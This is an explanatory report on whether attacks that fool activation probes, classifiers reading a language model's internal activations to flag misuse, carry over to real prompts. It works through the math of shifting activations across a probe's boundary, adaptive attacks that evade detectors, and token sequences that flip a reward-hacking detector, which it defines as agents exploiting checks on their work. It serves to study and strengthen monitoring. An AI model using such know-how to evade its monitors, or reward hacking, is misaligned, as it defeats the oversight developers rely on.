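# Adversarial robustness of activation probes: whether fooling a latent classifier carries over to a language model's inputs and outputs

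## What an activation probe reads and what it means to fool it

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a conversation, instead of text. The probe turns some of these numbers into a score for one property, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack or whether a bad answer could do someone serious harm. Researchers first built probes to study what language models represent internally, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that probes have since become a deployment tool too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses them to detect misuse in public versions of its Gemini model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) notes that agents (language models that act through software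 tools) increasingly rely on probes as monitors, and that a monitor in use faces kinds of attack absent from its training data.

People who want forbidden help have a reason to look for prompts that the model answers and the probe doesn't flag. Researchers often run a more convenient test, in which they change the activations directly and check whether the probe's classification flips. It isn't obvious how much a developer can learn from this test about attacks made through prompts, and that depends on how the probe computes its score.

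### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation, and the last layer's activations determine which token the model is likely to write next. Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers, so a 500-token message produces about four million numbers at every layer.

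A layer's latent space is the space its activations lie in. The input space is the set of texts, as token sequences, that a user can send. Latent space is continuous, so an experimenter can shift an activation by any amount along any coordinate. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, however, and each produces particular activations. An activation is reachable if some text in the input space produces it. A probe assigns a score to every point in latent space, reachable or not.

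The simplest kind is the linear probe, which has one weight for each coordinate of the activation (together the vector w) and a single extra number, the bias b. It computes the score

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation and w·x means "multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results". The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns that score into a number between 0 and 1, which the developer treats as the probability that the text is harmful. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text.

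Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with w = (2, −1), b = −1 and x = (2, 1). The score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The probe flags this activation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A real text has many tokens, each with its own score, and an aggregation rule such as taking the mean combines these scores into one.

To train a probe, a developer collects texts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and stores the activations from one layer. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model. An optimisation program then adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The activation in the example would have a penalty of 0.13 if its text was harmful and 2.13 if it was harmless, so the penalty is largest for confident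 mistakes. The language model's weights don't change.

This procedure is ordinary logistic regression. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI treat it as the baseline for monitoring a model through its activations, and test it and several refinements on a version of ChatGPT-4o. They note that the main burden comes before deployment, because people can't tell what an activation means from its numbers, so a probe may need a lot of labelled data. For content moderation, they had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand.

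Running a probe takes almost no compute compared with the usual alternative, an external classifier, which is a separate model that judges the text of a conversation. The classifier has to process the whole text, while the probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed to answer the user. The probe adds only a few thousand multiplications and additions per token.

### How well probes do when nobody is attacking

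McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, NeurIPS 2025). The probes took their input from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training texts, with high-stakes and low-stakes versions of similar situations, in four languages and several tones. They tested the probes on six existing datasets that looked quite different from the training texts, including medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, requests to use software tools, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

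The researchers report results mainly as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen high-stakes text a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The type of probe that did best in development reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B itself whether a conversation was high-stakes, it reached 0.929, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.877.

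By the researchers' formulas, the probe needs 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model used as a classifier needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The 70-billion-parameter model needs more than eight million times as many as the probe. Both ratios assume that the monitored model is running anyway. Running Llama-3.3-70B only to feed the probe would save no computation.

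A probe could score well just by detecting alarming words, in which case the activations would add little. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with a classifier based only on word statistics, which did far worse than the probe on the same datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a stricter comparison on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, which different people wrote using a different method, the same probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier fell to 0.640. So the activations carry information beyond vocabulary, but in three of the four models the probe's advantage shrank considerably when the style of the prompts changed.

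The 0.916 is also higher than a developer should expect in use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded every conversation whose stakes it rated as middling, though such conversations are common in real traffic. More importantly for this report, nobody wrote the test conversations to fool the probe. The researchers did write about 100 difficult prompts by hand, and the probe produced both false positives and false negatives on them. For example, it classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the classification. The researchers advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

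### Errors, thresholds and attacks

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but a deployed probe also needs a threshold. At a given threshold, the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases the probe misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is one minus the false negative rate. With a lower threshold, the probe catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

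At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe in the high-stakes study caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Even at that rate, most flags can be wrong when high-stakes conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000. This is why developers often use the probe as the first screen in a cascade, which passes doubtful cases to a detector that uses more compute.

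A threshold that works on one set of texts may fail on another, even without an attacker. In the comparison of XSTest and OR-Bench, a threshold at which the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts on XSTest let them catch only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench. At a different threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of those toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded bad. To judge how much a jailbreak raised a probe's false negative rate, readers need to know how many ordinary harmful prompts of the same style the probe already missed.

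A third measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output despite the defence. It differs from the false negative rate because an attack can evade the probe and still fail. If a strange prompt evades the probe but the model refuses or responds with nonsense, the probe has missed a harmful request, but the attack has failed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also considers timing, and counts an attack on a system with an alarm as a success only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.

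Success rates also depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven defences for agents against static and adaptive attackers. The static attacker prepares everything in advance and never queries the target, while the adaptive attacker watches how the system responds and revises its attacks. On one small model, the average success rate of the most successful attack against each defence rose from 21.7% in the static tests to 41.8% in the adaptive ones.

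The static figure comes from 420 cases, but the adaptive figure comes from only 40, which the researchers had picked out as vulnerable because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Some of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. None of the seven defences was an activation probe, but adaptive testing matters for any detector, because a low attack success rate in a static test may show only that the defence works against old attacks.

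### What an attacker can change

An attack on a probe can enter at several places, and published results are easy to misread without knowing which one the researchers used.

| What the attacker changes | Who can do this | Does some text produce the resulting activations? |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | Any user | Yes, by construction |
| The embeddings, before the first layer | Someone who runs the model | Not necessarily |
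| The activations at a later layer | Someone who runs the model | Not necessarily |
| The model's weights | The developer, anyone with a downloaded copy, and to a limited extent customers of a fine-tuning service | Yes, but in an altered model |

An input-space attack changes only the text the model receives, while an activation-space attack changes embeddings or activations directly. Changing embeddings counts as an activation-space attack, even though they come at the start of the model, because an experimenter can insert a vector that lies between the embeddings of two words and matches neither.

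An ordinary user of a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers, controls only the text they submit. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "query access", meaning that an attacker can submit queries and see the responses. Some services return more than the answer, such as the probabilities of alternative tokens. NIST uses "model control" to mean the ability to change the model's weights, either in a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service, where customers submit data for further training.

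An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none, with grey-box attacks in between. An attacker may know every weight of an open model but be able to send only text to a company's hosted copy. A user who knows nothing about the internals can still run an adaptive attack by noticing which requests the service blocks.

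Anyone who can carry out an activation-space attack is running the model themselves and could just leave the probe out. Researchers study these attacks as a stress test, because searching a continuous space is far easier than searching through texts, and an edit can show how badly a probe might fail if some text could produce the same effect. The first question about transfer is whether such a text exists.

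### Four questions about transfer

In the two-coordinate example, an experimenter who changes the activation from (2, 1) to (0, 1) lowers the score from 2 to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so the probe no longer flags it. A user can't edit the activation directly and would need to write a harmful request that leads the model to compute (0, 1) or another point below the threshold. Such a request may exist. But if every text that makes the request produces an activation that the probe flags, the experimenter has found a weakness that no user can exploit.

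Small random changes to a model's activations rarely change a probe's verdict, whereas an attacker's edit is effective because it shifts the activations in a particular direction. Random changes occur in ordinary use because a model's rounding errors vary with settings such as how many requests the machine handles at once, so the same text does not always produce exactly the same activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports a test of 768 probes under such variations. When both runs processed identical text, only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed. When rounding errors had led the model to write different words, 12.9% of verdicts changed.

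A false negative from the probe is a successful attack only if the model still produces the harmful output. This applies to attacks made with text as well as to edited activations. The layers after the probe's layer take the same activations as input, so an edit that lowers the probe's score may also change what the model writes. The model might still give the harmful help, or it might refuse, change the subject or produce gibberish. These outcomes can't be distinguished from the probe's score alone.

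A separate question is whether a prompt that fools the model also fools the probe. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and most jailbreaks were written to get past the refusal, with no probe in mind. Such a prompt could fool both, since the model's output and the probe depend on the same activations. Or the model might comply while its activations still indicate that the request is harmful, and the probe would then catch the cases in which the model's own training had failed. Developers who add a probe hope for this second outcome. Static and adaptive tests measure different things here, because an attacker who knows about the probe will look for a prompt that defeats both the model and the probe.

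The last of the four concerns defence. In latent adversarial training, developers train a model to behave well while a program perturbs its activations in the worst direction it can find. The resulting robustness may hold against real prompts, because training against the worst edits of a certain size also covers any text that changes the activations by no more than that amount. But a reworded prompt may shift the activations much further than any edit in training did, or at layers that the training never perturbed.

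In the literature on attacks, "transfer" most often means transfer between models, whereas the four questions above all arise within a single model. NIST calls an attack transferable when it affects models other than the one on which the attacker found it. This matters for security because people can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. But an attack on one model's activations could transfer easily to another's even if nobody had found a text that produces it in either. Defences can move between models too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests probes moved from a base model to a distilled one, which has been further trained to imitate another model's outputs. After the move, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts, compared with 29% to 42% before.

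## Theory: when a probe can be fooled while the model's behaviour stays the same

A linear probe's threshold sets a flat boundary in latent space, and the probe flags only the activations on one side. Fooling it means moving a harmful request's activation to the other side. Because the boundary is flat, a few lines of algebra give the shortest shift that does this. It is harder to determine how the shift affects the model's behaviour and whether any prompt could produce it.

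### The shortest shift that fools a linear probe

If the threshold is 0.5, the boundary is the set of activations whose score is 0, since σ(0) = 0.5. If an experimenter adds a shift δ to the activation x, the score changes from w·x + b to w·(x + δ) + b, a difference of w·δ. To move an activation with score s to the boundary, the experimenter needs a shift with w·δ = −s.

Many shifts satisfy that equation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ||w|| × ||δ||, where the double bars stand for a vector's ordinary length, and it reaches that maximum only when δ is parallel to w. The shortest shift therefore runs straight along w. Its length, which is the distance from the activation to the boundary, is

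|w·x + b| / ||w||

and the shift itself is

δ = −(w·x + b) w / ||w||²

In the earlier example, w = (2, −1), b = −1 and x = (2, 1), so the score is 2 and ||w|| is √5, or about 2.24. The distance is 2 / 2.24 = 0.89, and the shift is −2 × (2, −1) / 5 = (−0.8, 0.4). The shift moves the activation to (1.2, 1.4), where the score is 2.4 − 1.4 − 1 = 0. The probability is then exactly 0.5, which no longer exceeds the threshold.

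A probe's confidence is a poor measure of this distance. Doubling both w and b doubles the score to 4 and raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, but the boundary doesn't move, so the distance is still 0.89. With the original w and b, lowering the threshold to 0.1 moves the boundary to a score of −2.2 and increases the distance to 1.88, but it also produces more false positives.

The shift needed to fool a probe also depends on how the probe aggregates token scores. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, each with a score of 2. If the probe takes the mean, the experimenter can fool it by shifting every token's activation by 0.89, or a single token's by 500 times as much. If the probe takes the highest score, shifting one token does not fool it, because the other 499 still exceed the threshold.

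Random changes to an activation rarely flip a verdict that a deliberate edit flips easily, because the space has thousands of dimensions and the probe reads only one direction, w. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 coordinates, a random shift typically has only about a ninetieth of its length along w (1/√8,192). It would therefore have to be about 90 times as long as the shortest shift that reaches the boundary.

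### When the behaviour survives the shift

The layers after the probe's layer compute the reply from the same activation. Suppose they use only one number, (1, 2)·x, which is 4 at the original activation. The vector (1, 2) is orthogonal to w, since 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the shift along w leaves this number at 4. The model therefore writes the same reply and still fulfils the request, but the probe now misses it.

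Now suppose the model gives the harmful help only when w·x exceeds 1, the same threshold the probe uses. The shift lowers w·x from 3 to 1, which stops both the flag and the help. Any other edit that fools this probe would also stop the help.

Most cases probably lie in between. If the later layers use (3, 1)·x, which is the sum of the other two quantities, the shortest shift lowers this sum from 7 to 5, and the reply may change. The experimenter can avoid that risk by using the shift (−0.4, 1.2), which also brings the score to 0 but leaves (3, 1)·x at 7. This shift is longer, with a length of 1.26 instead of 0.89.

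The general condition follows from the same algebra. (The derivation is this report's own, though it uses only standard linear algebra.) Suppose the later layers depend on x only through k numbers, a₁·x to aₖ·x. Write w as the sum of two parts, one a combination of the vectors a₁ to aₖ and the other a remainder, w⊥, that is orthogonal to all of them. A shift that keeps the k numbers fixed must itself be orthogonal to every one of these vectors, so only w⊥ contributes to w·δ. If w⊥ is zero, no such shift changes the score at all. Otherwise, the shortest shift that fools the probe and leaves the output untouched has length

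|w·x + b| / ||w⊥||

An experimenter can fool the probe without changing the model's output exactly when w has a component that has no effect on the rest of the model. The smaller that component is, the larger the shift in activations must be.

The later layers of a real model are nonlinear and probably make some use of every direction, so a shift that leaves the output completely unchanged may not exist. An attacker doesn't need one, because a harmful answer in slightly different words is just as harmful. Whether the probe can be fooled while the model still gives harmful help depends on whether any of the activations that produce this help lie on the unflagged side of the probe's boundary. If some do, an experimenter can move an activation there.

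Nothing in a probe's training keeps those activations on the flagged side. Logistic regression gives weight to whatever predicts the labels on the training texts, whether or not the model uses it to write a reply. There is some evidence that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of two small models fed a linear probe's score and which fed the model's next token, then removed each group in turn. For a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and did not change the next token on any prompt. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token on every prompt and left the score at 101.8.

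The separation was weaker for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. On the same model, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of prompts. Most of that probe's score came from features that also fed the output. When the researchers removed those, the score fell to 2.9 and the next token changed in 67% of prompts. The toxicity result resembles the orthogonal case above, and the truthfulness result resembles the mixed case. But Palit and colleagues checked only the next token, and a model could produce the same next token and still give a different answer.

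Probes for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, are another example. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing activations along such a probe's direction corrected the model's output 0% of the time, across several architectures and sizes. The direction correlated with the error but did not cause it. An attacker may be able to change activations along such a direction while the behaviour continues, so this result could matter even to a developer who only wants a detector.

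### Which activations a prompt can produce

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a user can write 50,000 one-token prompts and 2.5 billion two-token prompts. The activations that prompts can produce remain separate points in latent space, however long the prompts get.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. With the usual building blocks of a language model, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by constructing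 one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore separate them with probability one, and training by gradient descent preserves this.

The proof requires smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It fails if, for example, two tokens have identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

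*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends the argument to steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The distance between a steered activation and the activation of some other prompt is again real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so the two coincide with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for the vectors experimenters usually use, differences between the average activations of two sets of prompts. Even if someone picks the vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next. The weight vector of a logistic-regression probe fits neither case exactly, but there is no obvious reason for it to be an exception.

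Someone attacking a probe can mostly ignore this theorem, because it concerns exact equality. The shift in the example leads to (1.2, 1.4), and almost certainly no text produces exactly that point. But any activation on the unflagged side will do if the model still gives the help. That side is half of the whole space, and it contains plenty of reachable activations, since ordinary harmless prompts often land there. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close real prompts can come to a steered activation.

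Their experiments give limited evidence about closeness. On three models with roughly half a billion to a billion parameters, they searched texts of the same length as the original prompt for the one whose activations were closest to the steered ones. In most cases this was the original prompt itself, to which the model responded as usual. In a separate test with longer prompts, those that got past the model's refusals had activations further from the steered ones than the original prompt's were. So a prompt can produce much the same behaviour as an edit without producing similar activations, and failing to find text that reproduces an edit doesn't show that the model is safe from prompts.

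The uniqueness results also treat activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. An activation made of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^8,192 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token in a prompt carries up to log₂(50,000) = 15.6 bits, so there are more prompts of 525 tokens than possible activations. Some of those prompts must share an activation, even if nobody ever finds a pair. Counting therefore can't settle whether reachable activations are sparse or crowded in any given region.

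*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of proof to extend the uniqueness result from activations to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. Two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities, so if "the same behaviour" meant identical probabilities, any rewording would almost surely change it. A useful test of whether behaviour has stayed the same is whether the model still gives the forbidden help.

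### How much less control text gives an attacker

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares attacks on activations with attacks on input tokens by counting bits. In both cases, the attacker wants to dictate the model's next words exactly. The attack multiplier κ (kappa) is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate for each input token whose activation they control. κ_token is the corresponding number when the attacker can only replace input tokens.

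Fort assumes that dictating one bit of output takes a fixed number of bits of input, which he calls the attack resistance, χ (chi). If V is the size of the vocabulary, one output token amounts to log₂(V) bits and therefore costs χ log₂(V) bits of input. An activation with d numbers of p bits each supplies d·p bits, which gives κ = d·p / (χ log₂(V)). Replacing a token supplies only log₂(V) bits, so κ_token = 1/χ. Dividing one by the other removes χ and leaves

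κ_token = κ · log₂(V) / (d·p)

For d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, the ratio is 15.6 / 8,192, or about 0.002. If controlling one activation let an attacker dictate 100 output tokens, controlling one input token would let them dictate about a fifth of an output token, so they would need about five input tokens for each output token.

The formula depends on χ being the same for both kinds of attack, though a model is trained extensively on tokens and not on arbitrarily edited vectors. It also counts all 16 bits of each number as useful to the attacker. Fort thinks the model probably uses fewer, and with 4 useful bits the ratio would be about 0.008. He measured a ratio of about 0.005 on a small model. His theory also allows edits of any size, and the abstract of the later version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), describes the resulting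 laws as upper bounds on how susceptible models are.

The ratio of 0.002 compares one token with one activation, but a user can write thousands of tokens, so text poses more of a threat than the ratio suggests. The attacker in Fort's theory also has a much harder task than someone trying to fool a probe, because dictating a 100-token answer word for word means fixing about 1,560 bits, while a probe's verdict is a single bit. If changing that bit took 20 bits of input, two freely chosen tokens would be enough. This calculation applies Fort's theory beyond its purpose, and a real attacker has fewer tokens to choose freely because the request must stay intact. Still, McKenzie and colleagues reversed one false alarm by removing a single word.

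An attacker can also do better than an average suggests. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory. It proves a limit on which outputs someone who controls only some of the tokens can get from a self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. But in its experiments, a few well-chosen input tokens could often make even the least likely next token the most likely one, so a limit on overall control doesn't rule out the specific change an attacker wants.

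The count applies only when all input enters the model as text. Fort points out that some systems insert encoded images or retrieved documents directly among the activations. Someone who supplies the image or document then has far more than 15.6 bits of control per position, without running the model.

### Edits that fail on an equivalent network

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, also contrast edits to activations with changes to the input, but they ask whether an attack on one network works on another. Their simplest case allows a full proof. The first network turns an input t into a vector φ(t) of H numbers, its representation, and computes the output

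f(t) = w·φ(t)

which has the same form as a linear probe's score without the bias. The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(t) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(t)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(t) = w·φ(t)

The two networks therefore compute the same function through different internal numbers.

If an attacker changes the input from t to t′, both networks output w·φ(t′), so the attack transfers exactly. If the attacker instead adds δ to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning Q leaves the weights unchanged.

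In the two-coordinate example, the shift (−0.8, 0.4) takes the first network to its boundary but can leave the second network's score unchanged. Suppose Q is a quarter turn, which takes (a, b) to (b, −a), and both networks keep the same bias of −1. The second network then represents the original input as (1, −2) and has weights (−1, −2), so its score is −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, the same as the first network's. Adding the shift gives (0.2, −1.6), whose score is still −0.2 + 3.2 − 1 = 2.

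For a general result, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection and take the most effective edit of a given length against the first network, which points along w. They define the transfer ratio R as the change this edit causes in the second network divided by the change it causes in the first. R is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. Its average is zero, and half the time it's negative, so the edit is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

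√(2 / (πH))

which is 0.012 at H = 4,096. On average, the edit has about an eightieth of its original effect.

The formula shows that the edit's average effect falls only as 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions, although the paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with H. The chance of an unusually strong effect does fall exponentially, since the probability that |R| is at least t is no more than 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). At H = 4,096, the probability that the edit keeps a tenth or more of its effect is below three in a billion.

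This proof concerns transfer between models. It doesn't show whether text can produce the edit, i.e. whether some input t′ has the representation φ(t) + δ. If such an input existed, it would work equally well on both networks, because they compute the same function. So if edited activations fail on a second model, a developer can't conclude that prompts will fail there too. For the same reason, scrambling a model's internal coordinates, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible defence against edits made on another model, wouldn't protect against a prompt.

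The researchers acknowledge that real models also differ in more than their coordinates. Two models trained separately don't compute the same function, so input-space attacks may not transfer exactly. Two fine-tuned copies of one model, however, have nearly the same coordinates, so Q is close to the identity matrix and the theory allows an edit to transfer almost intact.

### Bounds that hold against every attack

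A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack of a given kind and size can succeed. For a linear probe and edits to a single activation x, the distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ||w||, provides one, because no shorter shift can change the probe's classification.

For other classifiers, researchers often use the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Dividing the classifier's margin by this constant gives a radius within which the classification can't change. For a linear probe's score, the constant is ||w||, and the radius is the same distance as before.

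If the Lipschitz constant is unknown, randomized smoothing can supply a bound. It replaces the classifier's output with an average over many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, shows that smoothing amounts to imposing a Lipschitz limit that depends only on the noise. With two classes and noise of standard deviation ν, the certified radius is ν times Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies assigned to the majority class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 90% of the copies agree, the radius is 1.28ν. For a linear probe, the radius again equals |w·x + b| / ||w||, so smoothing would add nothing, though it could certify more complicated probes.

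These radii all apply to edits in latent space. To turn one into a guarantee about prompts, a developer would need to know how far a change of wording can move the activation. *CluCERT* (2025) instead certifies text classifiers against a limited number of word substitutions. The classifier labels many versions of a text, each based on a random selection of its words. If an attacker has replaced 5 words out of 100 and each version keeps 10, then 58% of the possible selections contain none of the replaced words, so the classifier's output on those can't have changed. One limitation is that the proof treats two probabilities as approximately independent. A more important one is that the certificate covers only a limited number of substitutions, while a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

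No published certificate appears to cover every step from the input text to an activation probe's output. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trains toxicity classifiers on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each of which ends by applying the linear probe's formula, σ(w·x + b), to the last layer. It doesn't try to certify the earlier layers, arguing that existing proof methods become too imprecise in deep models and that there is no workable definition of a small, meaningful change to a text.

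Instead, they collected the activations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around them and asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score in the box is

the sum over all i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ), plus b

so one calculation settles the matter. Every box failed for all three classifiers, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. This remained so when they lowered the threshold until the classifier caught every toxic text in their evaluation set.

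These failures are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. Suppose three toxic texts have the activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 0). The probe from the example gives them scores of 1, 3 and 5, so it flags them all. But the box around them has a corner at (1, 2), where the score is −1. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more closely, yet the worst corner still combines the least favourable value of every coordinate, and with thousands of coordinates there may be no real text near it. The boxes also left out many toxic texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts, so even a passing result would have been little evidence about the rest.

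As an alternative, they modelled the toxic activations as a mixture of Gaussians and calculated what share of the mixture scored above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures describe random draws from the mixture, whereas an attacker looks for toxic texts that score below the threshold.

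Kezins and colleagues couldn't produce a prompt for any of the failing points, and they consider it impossible to recover one from a single activation. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the activations of every token, and it works on activations that came from a prompt, which may not be true of a corner of a box.

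## Experiments on edited activations: whether the effect survives in real text and in other models

Kezins and colleagues found points in latent space where a classifier fails, but found no text that produces them. Other researchers have compared edited activations with text on the same model, or tested whether an edit still works in a second model. Most of these experiments didn't use a probe on the monitored model's own activations, so they are only indirect evidence about such probes.

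### How much control text gives, as measured

Fort tested his bit-counting theory on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each trial paired a random string of tokens with a random target continuation, and an attack succeeded only if the model produced the target exactly. In separate versions of the experiment, Fort either added arbitrary values to the activations of a few tokens just after the embedding layer or only replaced tokens. He defined the limit of an attacker's control as the target length at which half the attempts succeeded.

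An attacker who controlled one token's activation could dictate about 24 output tokens. An attacker who edited the text instead had to replace about 12 tokens to dictate one output token, 17 to dictate two and 33 to dictate four. Averaged over the three lengths, that is about 8 replaced tokens per output token, so each replaced token dictated about 0.12 output tokens. Dividing 0.12 by 24.2 gives the measured ratio of 0.005, compared with the predicted 0.002.

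Based on the effect of editing one activation, the theory predicts that an attacker would need to replace about 22 tokens for each output token. The attacker needed only about 8, so text attacks were 2.6 times as powerful as predicted. Fort suggests that the model responds more readily to each bit of a token because it was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The result would also fit the theory if the attacker could use only about 6 of the 16 bits in each number in an activation. Text attacks probably require fewer than 8 replaced tokens per output token, because Fort's search tried only a small part of the possible token combinations.

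Fort measured control through activations on eight models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that changing one activation could control between 24 and 128 output tokens. In the Pythia family, this number grew roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates in the activation. By the same theory, text should give even less control relative to activations in larger models. With 8,192 coordinates, as in Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio would be about 0.0001. But Fort compared text with activations only on the 70-million-parameter model, so that figure is an extrapolation.

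Edited activations controlled the output just as strongly when 100 random tokens separated them from it. With 2,000 tokens in between, one activation still controlled about 8 output tokens. This matters for systems that insert encoded documents among the activations, because an attacker's document could come long before the answer.

Fort's results compare two amounts of control, but they don't show whether a particular edit, such as one that moves a harmful request's activations across a probe's boundary, has a counterpart in text. The trials included no harmful requests or probes.

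### An edit that didn't survive conversion to text

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tried to convert vectors into tokens. They had built a detector for reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns its reward by exploiting the check on its work instead of doing the task. An encoder with 14 million parameters turns a trajectory (a record of the task, the agent's explanations, its commands and their results) into a vector of 128 numbers, and a linear probe scores that vector.

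The probe worked well on ordinary data. On 690 trajectories from tasks it hadn't seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. On the 442 trajectories that GPT-5.4 also judged, the probe's AUROC was 0.965 and GPT-5.4's was 0.951.

Belenky and colleagues then searched for short inputs that maximized the probe's score. When they allowed any vectors as input to the encoder, they found some that the probe classified as a hack with high probability. When they replaced each vector with the nearest token, the result was near-gibberish and the high score disappeared. On its own, this result could suggest that the weakness exists only in continuous space.

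However, searching over the tokens themselves produced sequences whose probability of a hack was as close to 0 or 1 as the researchers wanted. In one sequence constructed to look clean, replacing a single token raised that probability from 0.003 to 0.877 (the score before the sigmoid rose from −5.8 to 2.0).

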